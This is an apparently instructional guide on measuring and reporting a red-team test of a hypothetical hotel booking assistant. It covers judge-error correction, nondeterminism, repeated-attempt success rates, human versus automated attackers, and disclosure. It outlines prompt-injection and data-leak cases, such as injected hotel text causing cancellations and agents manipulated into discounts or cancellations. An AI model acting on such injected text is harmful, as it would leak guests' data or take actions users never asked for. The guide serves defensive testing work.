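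The grid divided the 600 inputs evenly among three languages and two account types, giving six categories of 100, each with the same mix of risks and functions. The tester sends each input five times and uses the reserve to replace any requests lost to errors. For simplicity, one model judge marks every response in this example, and people then read every response it flags. The results below are invented.

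| Category | Attempts flagged, of 500 | Flags confirmed by people | Inputs with a confirmed success, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, standard account | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| English, loyalty account | 33 | 10 | 6 |
| Spanish, standard account | 41 | 16 | 8 |
| Spanish, loyalty account | 42 | 19 | 9 |
| Turkish, standard account | 45 | 22 | 10 |
| Turkish, loyalty account | 60 | 37 | 15 |
| Total | 248 | 104 | 48 |

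The 48 inputs are the endpoint successes that the tester compared with the local copy. The judge wrongly flags only 5% of failures, but failures far outnumber successes, so fewer than half of the flagged responses were actual successes.

Trying each input five times increases false alarms if the tester counts an input as successful when the judge flags any attempt. If the assistant never failed and the judge wrongly flagged 5% of responses, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag per input would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. About 136 of the 600 inputs would then look successful.

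### Correcting for the judge's errors

People who read only the flagged responses can remove false alarms but can't find the successes that the judge missed. A standard correction accounts for both errors. If θ is the true success rate, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

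In the last category, the judge flagged 60 of 500 attempts, or 12%. The estimated true rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 9.3%, which is about 47 attempts. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 would miss 9 or 10 of these and catch 37, which matches the number that people confirmed.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and shows that raw results from an imperfect judge overstate low rates and understate high ones. For the hotel judge, the crossover is at 20%, so the raw figures for all six categories are probably too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that the judge's sensitivity must exceed its false-positive rate, since otherwise the judge does no better than guessing.

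The corrected estimate of 9.3% has a wide interval, from about 1.5% to 15% by the method Lee and colleagues propose. Most of that width comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 100 labelled failures, 5 of them wrongly flagged as successes. If the true false-positive rate were 0.08, the corrected estimate would fall to 5.6%. Lee and colleagues advise labelling more of whichever kind of response adds most to the uncertainty, which here is failures, and those are plentiful.

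The correction doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined model judges on working multi-turn agents that carry out transactions, similar to the hotel assistant. The judges caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present. The paper argues that zero flags from such a judge put no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the responses. The hotel tester therefore has people read a random sample of unflagged responses from each category, including any category with no flags.

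Error rates measured on one set of answers may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well one judge marked biology answers from two models, using sensitivity minus false-positive rate as the score. The judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. By the same measure, the hotel judge would score 0.75. Applying one shared correction to both models could give results that confidently favoured the worse one.

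Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed equally often against two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates still differ, at 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

The hotel judge's error rates are based on the local copy's responses, so the tester should check them against labelled responses from the endpoint. The check should cover each language, since Mu's two test sets were entirely in English and a judge may be less accurate in Turkish. Without this check, a difference between languages in the results table might reflect the judge's errors rather than the endpoint's behaviour.

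### Why repeats differ even at temperature zero

A remote endpoint often gives different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero. The answers should be identical, because at that setting the software always takes the most probable token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes identical answers as a common assumption when the random seed is also fixed.

Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, if a machine rounds every result to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1, and the total becomes 1,001. A language model performs a huge number of additions, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

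*The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order would change from one request to the next, which rounding alone doesn't explain. A server saves time by processing requests from several customers together in a batch. The calculation usually comes out the same way every time if the batch size is the same, but a different batch size can make the software split up its sums differently. The hotel assistant's answer could therefore depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

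Other researchers have observed nondeterminism in LLM outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) queried OpenAI's API with fixed seeds over thousands of answers and found that differences were rare and clustered at a small number of token positions. It identifies changes in batching as the most common source of numerical noise. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 hardware and software configurations and notes that users often can't control the hardware that runs their requests.

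Even on their own four graphics processors, Chouldechova and colleagues got slightly different answers when they repeated prompts with the model set to always choose the most probable token, which should give identical answers. As a result, some prompts succeeded on some repeats and failed on others. The researchers suspected the low-precision number format and the way the software split the model across processors.

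*Beyond Reproducibility* notes that the same noise shifts token probabilities at higher temperatures. Random sampling will usually hide this shift. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, and suggest averaging over several sessions. For the hotel test, the tester records the time of every attempt and, if the client knows it, the temperature. At temperature zero, five attempts will probably produce nearly identical responses, so the last four add little information.

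### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates an underlying quantity, and that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Three things define the quantity: the goals, which are the harmful requests that the inputs represent; the conditions, which include the attacker's resources and the system's settings; and the criterion for success. The judge determines how accurately the measured rate reflects that quantity.

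The rule for combining attempts matters as much as the judge. If p is an input's chance of success on one attempt, then

one-attempt rate = average of p over the inputs,

best-of-K rate = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ over the inputs.

One published comparison reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for one attack method and 31% for a rival. The first method sampled 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and kept the one a scoring model rated highest. The rival sampled one response per request. An input with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

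Chouldechova's group then repeated part of that experiment, generating 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings, which mostly controlled how random the output was. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. A small chance per attempt barely affects the one-attempt rate, but gives a large chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

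A second experiment used 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, with no jailbreak. With 50 attempts each at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same plain requests with one attempt, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated attempts alone may account for much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage. The models are old and the temperature is far above normal, but repeated attempts can raise the chance of at least one success on any system that gives varying answers.

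In the hotel results, people confirmed successes in 104 of 3,000 attempts (3.5%) and for 48 of 600 inputs (8%). Both rates describe the same night, so a report that gives a "success rate" without saying whether it counts attempts or inputs could mislead the client by a factor of more than two.

If an input has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵) and an 87% chance in 100. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the chance stays at 2%. Those assumptions fail if the provider restricts the account or the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

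This calculation is also wrong for an average over many inputs. The next table compares two invented assistants with the same one-attempt rate.

| Attempts per input | Every input has a 2% chance | 2% of inputs always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

A patient attacker would eventually get almost any input past the first assistant, but would need to find the right input for the second.

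Comparisons between kinds of risk can also mislead because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, one risk's prompts may be much harder than another's. If the hotel assistant misstates prices more often than it leaks data, the inputs about prices may have been easier. Comparing languages is fairer because each language has the same mix of risks, though the Turkish inputs could still be better written than the English ones.

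### How much 100 inputs can show

In the first category, standard accounts in English, people found no real success on any of the 100 inputs. If a share q of all such inputs would succeed within five attempts, the chance that 100 independently chosen inputs all fail is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when q is 2.95%, so the 95% upper bound on q is about 3%.

The bound assumes that the judge missed none of the inputs that worked. If it always missed the same fifth of them, the bound would rise to about 3.7%. Like the Good-Turing estimate, the bound applies only to further inputs of the same kind.

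Calculating the bound from the category's 500 attempts instead of its 100 inputs would wrongly lower it to 0.6%, because the five attempts with each input are not independent. Suppose that 2% of the generator's inputs always work and the rest never do. A sample of 100 inputs would contain none of the working ones 13% of the time, and sending each input five times wouldn't change that. But a tester who treated the 500 attempts as independent would put the chance of seeing no success at about 1 in 24,000.

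The 0.6% figure would be right for the one-attempt rate if every input had the same chance of success. With no successes, the tester can't tell whether that is true, so 3% is the safe bound. To lower it to 0.6%, the tester would need to try about 500 different inputs once each.

The same problem affects categories in which some attacks succeeded. Suppose the 37 confirmed successes in the last category came from four inputs that worked all five times, two that worked three times, two that worked twice and seven that worked once. The confirmed one-attempt rate is 7.4%, and treating all 500 attempts as independent would give a 95% interval of about 5% to 10%.

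A better interval comes from a cluster bootstrap, which treats each input and its five attempts as one unit. The tester draws 100 inputs at random from the category, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which here would run from roughly 3% to 12%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, resampled whole papers in this way 10,000 times. It also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, so the interval covered uncertainty about both the sample and the judge's accuracy. The hotel tester should do the same for the corrected rate of 9.3%, because the interval from Lee and colleagues treats the attempts as independent.

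### Which figures survive an adaptive search

All these estimates assume that the tester fixed the inputs before seeing any responses. On the second night, the search chooses each input based on earlier results, so its inputs aren't a random sample and the 3% bound doesn't apply to them. If the search fails 100 times in a row, it may have tried only variations of one bad idea.

The formula for correcting the judge still works if people measure the judge's error rates on the search's responses. The rates from the first night can't be reused, because the search uses the judge's verdict as its reward and may learn to produce false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear connection between how long an attack had been optimising its inputs and how harmful people rated the answers. Even a corrected rate would describe only the requests that the search sent, and wouldn't predict how often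 another attacker would succeed.

The calculation for repeated attempts is the most reliable because it concerns one fixed input. The tester must estimate that input's chance of success from fresh attempts, such as the 20 set aside to confirm each finding, and leave out the success that first drew attention to it, which would make the input look more reliable than it is. If all 20 fresh attempts fail, the chance per attempt could still be as high as 14%. An input with a 2% chance would fail all 20 times in two cases out of three.

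A finding can be real without a success rate. If the transcript shows another guest's arrival date, the assistant leaked it, even if no one can reproduce the leak. Chouldechova and colleagues also accept red teaming as an "existence proof" and instead criticize comparisons of success rates.

### Cheap repeats on a local copy

A local copy makes it practical to measure low success rates. By running an input 1,000 times, the tester can estimate a 2% success rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. Doing this for all 48 successful inputs would take under seven hours locally, at 7,200 conversations an hour. At the endpoint, it would take 80 hours and cost $672.

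Fixing the seed and settings leaves some numerical noise, but the tester can remove that too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that specially written calculation routines can produce identical outputs even when batch sizes vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that such routines slow the server, and describes LLM-42, a project that enforces exact repeats only for requests that need them.

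Repeating inputs on the local copy doesn't increase the number of inputs tested, so 100 inputs run 1,000 times each still give a 3% upper bound if none succeeds. The repeats can still help the tester decide how to use endpoint requests. If most inputs succeed nearly always or nearly never on the copy, repeating them at the endpoint will add little, and the tester should send new inputs instead. If many have a small chance of success, repeating them at the endpoint is worthwhile because an attacker could do the same.

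## Using the results to plan manual tests and write the report

After two nights, the hotel tester has several dozen confirmed successes and thousands of responses counted as failed attacks. The failures can be as useful as the successes for planning manual tests, because how an attack failed often indicates which layer stopped it.

### Reading patterns in the responses

A pattern in the fuzzing results usually has more than one possible explanation. The tester can usually check the most likely one against the main alternative by sending a harmless request that differs from the attack in only one way.

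| Pattern | Likely explanation | Rival explanation | Harmless comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same short error, within half a second | A guardrail stopped the request before the model read it | The login expired, or the server couldn't parse the request | An ordinary question of the same length and punctuation, from the same account |
| Refusals in varied wording, at normal speed | The model is declining | The lookup tool is failing, and the model is explaining this in its own words | The same request about the tester's own booking |
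| An answer that stops in mid-sentence | An output filter cut it off | The answer hit a length limit, or the connection dropped | A request for a longer harmless text, such as the full cancellation policy |
| A steady return to the subject of hotels | A rule in the system prompt limits the assistant's subjects | The model avoids this particular subject wherever it runs | A harmless question that has nothing to do with travel |
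| Success on some repeats and failure on others | The request lies near the boundary between what the model accepts and refuses | Conditions changed between repeats, or the judge marked similar answers differently | An ordinary question repeated at the same times, and a second reading of the saved answers |

If the ordinary question in the first row gets a normal answer, a guardrail is the more likely explanation. If it gets the same error, the content of the attack wasn't the cause. The question's punctuation has to match the attack's because a stray quotation mark can also cause an error.

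Refusals can be mistaken for evidence of good security. If the assistant reads out the tester's own booking but refuses to discuss the other account's, it is distinguishing between the two. If it can't find either booking, the lookup may be down, and that night's refusals can't be used to judge how well the assistant protects guests.

If the endpoint returns the full cancellation policy, a length limit can't be why the shorter answer stopped early. The tester then repeats the original request a few times to distinguish a filter, which tends to cut the answer wherever the same content appears, from a dropped connection, which can cut it anywhere.

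If an assistant responds to a question about baking bread by steering the conversation back to hotels, it probably has a rule limiting which topics it discusses. That rule could be in the system prompt or in a separate topic filter. If the local copy redirects the same question with the real system prompt but answers it without the prompt, the prompt is enough to explain the behaviour.

Mixed results from repeating the same input have the most possible causes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran fixed prompts on several models at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, but the verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Numerical noise could therefore explain a few mixed results at temperature zero, but probably not 200 mixed inputs out of 600. At higher temperatures, random sampling also produces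 mixed results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimated that a single response per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, so an input that failed once may be worth trying again, especially if similar inputs succeeded.

The client's logs can answer many of these questions faster than further requests can. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) found in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* that automated attackers improved more after a failure when the diagnosis drew on the target's own record of what it had observed and reasoned. A human tester would presumably benefit too, so the hotel tester should ask for the tool calls and filter decisions behind the most puzzling failures.

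### Questions for a person to answer

Before starting a manual test, the tester writes down the question to answer and the evidence that would settle it. The plan doesn't need to include the wording of any attack, since the tester will adapt that to the assistant's replies. The following questions are better suited to manual testing than to the broad pass.

| What a person adds | Question | Evidence that would settle it |
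|---|---|---|
| A long conversation | Does the assistant still protect other guests' bookings after an hour of ordinary requests? | Details of the other test account's booking in an answer |
| Business logic | Can a guest with a standard account get the loyalty scheme's refund through steps that are each permitted? | A refund in the dummy reservation system's log that contradicts the published terms |
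| A chain of faults | Can text in a hotel description change what the assistant later does with a booking? | A logged tool call that the guest didn't ask for |
| Proof of impact | Did a date in an answer come from the other account's record? | A new date in the answer after the client changes the record |

Most of the hotel test's automated inputs were single messages. A human tester can talk to the assistant for an hour, notice an odd remark in the tenth reply and follow it up twenty messages later. Testing the refund question also requires knowing the travel company's terms. A judge that evaluates one response at a time might approve every step, even though the guest ends up with money the company never meant to pay.

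Chained faults are hard to score automatically for a similar reason. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation in which Microsoft's red team got a system to reveal its internal functions, got it to write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote the prompt injections by hand. A list of function names would probably rate as a minor leak if nobody had asked what an attacker could do with it.

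Some steps in an attack chain don't involve the model. In another of Microsoft's cases, an AI product that processed videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. A malicious video file could make the server send requests to internal systems that an outsider couldn't reach. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. Language fuzzing would not have found this fault, so a manual tester should also look at what the assistant accepts besides text.

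Proving impact often requires knowledge that neither the tester nor the judge has. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) acknowledges that its automated scoring was second best, because telling whether a violation was harmful could take expertise. Bullwinkel and colleagues brought in subject experts when they couldn't assess an answer themselves. For the hotel test, the expert might be the person who handles refund disputes.

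Automated attackers can now do some of this work too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The researchers tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after giving it a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It cut an item's price to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to be sold at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. These are faults of business logic, similar to those in the hotel plan. However, the researchers chose the three goals, and choosing the hotel's goals still takes someone who knows which outcomes would hurt the company.

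### Do people or tools find more?

Published comparisons disagree, mainly because they gave people and tools different tasks.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers at the data company Scale AI attack versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. The testers tried to make the models comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of logs from Crucible, a website owned by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. Visitors to the site try to defeat protected language models, often by extracting a hidden string. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a competition with over 500 participants and ran an automated search on 29 of the same scenarios, in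 which an AI agent reads text that an attacker has planted. In OpenAI's 2026 comparison, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a later competition, and the researchers compared them with the original human attacks.

| Comparison | What people had | What the automation had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three testers per request, 30 minutes each, any number of turns | Six methods, one turn each | People succeeded on 20 to 65 percentage points more requests than the six methods combined |
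| Mulla and colleagues | An average of 8 attempts per session | An average of 472.5 attempts per session | Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried with some automation, 47.6% without |
| Nasr and colleagues | Usually fewer than 500 people per scenario, competing for prizes | One search per scenario, up to 800 queries | At least one person succeeded in every scenario, the search in 69% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Attacks written for the competition | A trained attacker that could query the target repeatedly | The attacker succeeded in substantially more scenarios |

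Li's result reflects conversation length as much as the use of human attackers. Almost 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, while the automated methods had only one. Human testing also took far longer, with first attempts alone taking up to 120 hours for each defence, at 30 minutes for each of 240 requests. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human testing is superior.

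Their testers did expose a danger in relying on automated scores. The CYGNET defence had resisted automated attacks better than representation rerouting, but human testers succeeded more often against CYGNET than against representation rerouting, with a 70.4% success rate against CYGNET. The automated figures for CYGNET came from its developers' paper, so the comparison is loose. Still, a client who chose between two assistants on automated results alone could pick the one that people find easier to attack.

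Automation does better in the Crucible figures, but users chose their own methods. Someone who can solve a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a script. People who lose interest after five tries also count as manual users, while those who write scripts may be more skilled or more determined. Mulla and colleagues discuss the bias towards harder challenges and say that their classification of sessions, based on request counts, timing and language models' verdicts, is approximate.

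Persistence mattered on Crucible, where only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. A script can keep trying after hundreds of failures, and there it also had an unmistakable sign of success. The hotel tester has such a sign for a leaked booking number but not for a misleading answer about refunds.

Mulla's group recommends that people find a promising idea and then use a script to explore its variations. The advice is sensible, but the success rates don't show that this works better than automation alone. Users who combined manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, against 76.9% for those who used only automation. The mixed group may have faced harder challenges, or turned to scripts only after failing by hand.

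Participants in Nasr's competition collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios and needed fewer queries than the automated search. But only three of them attempted every scenario individually. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the search, and the other two did worse than it. A company that hires one tester may therefore get results no better than a good tool's. The search would probably also have done better with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot from one run to the next.

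The competition also shows why a success rate from manual testing means little. Without a defence, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.8% when a filter was added. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Organisers paid $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. Who took part and how hard they tried also differed between challenges. The hotel tester should report what the manual tests found, and calculate rates only from repeated attempts at a fixed input.

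By 2026, automated attackers had improved. GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI trained GPT-Red, roughly matched the human attacks with a single attempt and no access to the target. It did better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. During training, GPT-Red sometimes had access to the target's full record of actions and often to its token probabilities, which a guest account wouldn't provide. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it didn't explore. Chouldechova and colleagues also consider manual work critical for finding new kinds of attack.

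Developers still pay people to attack their systems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan held rounds of its public prompt injection competition from late 2025 to August 2026, and several AI developers are sponsoring a separate three-week bug bounty on production agents. This is weak evidence about whether people or automated tools find more vulnerabilities, because developers also want new human attacks as training data.

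Some papers use "human" to describe prompts that people wrote earlier. *AutoRed* (2025), for example, compares its generated attacks with "human red teaming instructions", which are published sets of prompts that nobody adapted to the models under test. Beating these prompts doesn't show that a tool outperforms a human tester, so a client reading the headline result should check whether the comparison was with a tester or with existing prompts.

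Microsoft's account of testing 100 products comes closest to the hotel tester's situation, though it contains no controlled comparison. Its red team could no longer test so many products by hand, so it built PyRIT to test more widely. People still set priorities, designed attacks on whole systems and judged unfamiliar harms. Similarly, in the hotel test, the tool covers the grid and people follow up the leads it can't score.

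### Choosing which leads to follow

Suppose three leads remain after the second night.

- One answer contained an arrival date that matches the other test account's booking. The assistant may have read the record, or it may have guessed the date.
- The assistant wrote a short story when a guest asked for one, although the travel company wants it to discuss only travel.
- Another answer included two sentences that resemble the system prompt. They may be real instructions or plausible inventions.

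A common way to rank leads is to divide the expected harm by the work. Srivastava and colleagues describe risk as the likelihood that someone exploits a weakness, combined with the severity of the result. For planning, the tester can replace that likelihood with the chance that the manual test will confirm a fault:

score = probability × impact / hours.

The tester estimates the probability, and the client helps to rate the impact from 1 to 10.

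| Lead | Probability | Impact | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic writing | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Possible exposure of another test account's booking | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Partial disclosure of instructions | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |

The formula ranks the short story first and gives a possible leak of guests' data the same priority as two sentences of instructions. If only four hours remained, a tester who followed it would spend one on off-topic writing and have three left for a booking test that needs four.

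Part of the problem is the impact scale, which rates exposing a guest's booking as only five times as bad as writing a story. The booking lead would need an impact above 18 to come first, but the scale ends at 10. The formula also gives high priority to testing leads that are already nearly certain. The off-topic lead has a probability of 0.9, so it hardly needs a manual test, and the tester could report it from the existing transcripts.

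A simple correction is to test every high-impact lead before the others. The tester and client agree on a threshold before they see the leads, for example an impact of 8 or more. They use the formula only to order the leads within each group. The booking lead now comes first, followed by off-topic writing and then the instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly advise starting from the possible harm and working back to how an attacker might cause it.

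Under this rule, a lead with a 5% chance and an impact of 10 would come ahead of everything in the lower group, and several such leads could use up the whole session. The tester can limit this by spending half an hour on each high-impact lead at first and continuing only if something turns up. In Li's study, successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, though the study's 30-minute limit kept that average down and the models were small. Any high-impact lead that the tester sets aside should appear in the report as unresolved.

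Two of the three leads may take less time than planned. The client can change the arrival date in the fictional booking, and the tester can ask again in a new conversation. If the answer changes to match, the assistant is reading the record. To check the two sentences of instructions, the tester compares them with the real system prompt, which the client supplied for the local copy.

The reserve can probably cover the manual tests because people send messages slowly. At 30 an hour, the full seven hours would use 210 requests. However, the travel company has to extend the test into a third session under the same rules of engagement.

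### Writing the report

No agreed standard exists for what such a report should cover. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found significant open questions about what "red teaming" means. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that current methods have no standard definition of success. Readers can therefore interpret the findings only if the report describes the test in detail.

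| Item | Entry for the hotel test |
|---|---|
| Access level | Endpoint and two guest accounts, the system prompt, and a local copy of the public model for rehearsal |
| Dates | Two six-hour windows and one manual session, with the time of any change the client made |
| Configuration | Model version, sampling settings, filter settings and tools, with a dummy reservation system in place of the real one |
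| Requests sent | The number for each purpose, with errors, blocks and retries counted separately |
| Judge | The written definition of success, the judge's measured error rates, and which responses people read |
| Reproduction rate | Successes out of 20 fresh attempts at each finding |
| Impact | What someone could obtain or change, with the log entry or transcript that proves it |
| Untested areas | The real reservation system's own checks, heavy load, training data, other languages, and leads dropped for lack of time |

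Each finding also needs its own record. Microsoft's red team describes a finding by the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. If the manual test confirms the booking lead, the system is the hotel assistant with its production settings, and the actor is any guest with an account. The weakness is a lookup that accepts a booking number without checking whose it is, and the impact is that one guest can learn when another will be away from home. If 14 of 20 fresh attempts succeeded, the report should give that count, since "reproducible" could mean anything from one success to 20. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least ten samples per prompt for deployment decisions, so 20 is a reasonable number.

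The severity of a finding can depend on who triggers it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it. If the assistant gives the wrong cancellation deadline to guests who ask a plain question, many people will lose money without anyone attacking the system. The report should rank that above the same error produced by a contrived conversation.

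Software can assemble much of this record. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper about Dreadnode's own product, describes an agent that turns a tester's stated goals into attack scripts, runs them and sends the results to a platform that produces findings and compliance reports. This saves typing and reduces copying errors. A person still has to check that the stated impact is real, because even a well-formatted report can repeat a judge's mistakes.

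Testers should leave the working attack text out of the main report, which executives, lawyers and suppliers may read. Testers can send the text, encrypted, to the engineers who will fix the fault, along with the steps to reproduce it.

### Retesting after a repair

The hotel tester starts the retest by repeating the original attack 20 times. If it still works, the repair has failed. Even if the attack stops working, the company may have blocked only that wording.

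The failure of an old attack can be weak evidence that a model is secure. In Nasr's experiments, a fixed attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with any of seven defences, while a search that adapted to each defence succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. The template also failed on GPT-5 Mini without any defence, so its failure against the defences was not evidence that they worked. OpenAI found a similar but much smaller gap with a newer model, GPT-5.6. The model resisted every human attack replayed from the 2025 competition, but new attacks from GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and tested it without the filters that would normally surround it.

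A retest therefore needs new inputs aimed at the same weakness, and the client sees these inputs only after the retest. For a fault in the model's behaviour, the tester might send 60 new inputs five times each. With the 20 original attempts and 50 control inputs, the total is 370 requests, which take 37 minutes and cost $5.18. If all 60 inputs fail, almost 5% of similar inputs could still succeed.

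The control inputs are needed because a repair can make the product worse at ordinary tasks. A repair that blocks attacks on a hotel assistant isn't successful if the assistant also refuses to change a guest's dinner reservation. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either of two filters that checked for injected instructions.

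The booking fault needs a different retest because the repair belongs in ordinary code. The lookup should take the account number from the login and ignore any account number the model supplies. An engineer can verify this by reading the code, and the tester can confirm it with a few requests for the other account's booking. If the company instead adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant not to reveal other guests' bookings, the lookup will still return them to the model, and the tester should report the fault as unrepaired.

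One round of testing may not be enough. Microsoft's team alternated testing and repairs on its Phi-3 models until the models withstood a wide range of attacks. The team also warns that repairs can introduce new risks. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating the work whenever the application changes substantially. For the travel company, a new model or tool would be such a change.

### Deciding who owns a fault and who should hear about it

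To decide whether the travel company or the model's provider is responsible for a fault, the tester can ask whether the fault would remain if the company replaced the model. The booking lookup would still accept the wrong account's number, so the travel company is responsible for that fault. The provider is responsible if the model gives prohibited answers even with a plain system prompt and no tools, which the tester can check through an account where the provider permits such tests.

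The model provider and the travel company usually share responsibility for fixing prompt injection. Suppose text in a hotel description leads the assistant to cancel a booking. The provider can train the model to ignore such text, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output. The travel company should therefore require the guest's confirmation before every cancellation, whatever the provider does. The report should list the two repairs separately, each with an owner and a date, or each company may wait for the other.

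The tester reports every finding to the travel company. For a serious one, such as the booking fault, the tester calls the named contact the same day instead of saving it for the report. The company should then search its logs for signs that someone has already exploited the fault. If real guests' data has leaked, the company's lawyers need to decide whether it must notify regulators and the guests.

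The model provider should hear about weaknesses in its model or classifiers, because other customers also depend on them. The findings are normally confidential, so the rules of engagement should specify whether the client or the tester will report them. The same applies to the cloud company and the reservation firm. Each supplier should receive only the findings about its own part of the system, without guests' data or details of another supplier's weaknesses.

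Researchers have handled publication in a similar way. Li's group got permission to attack the one commercial system in its study and notified every defence's developers before releasing its results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on the competition that OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red. Participating AI developers received the full attack data on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes for AI security received everything. The public got the evaluation software and a selection of attacks on open-weight models, but not the attacks that had worked on commercial ones.
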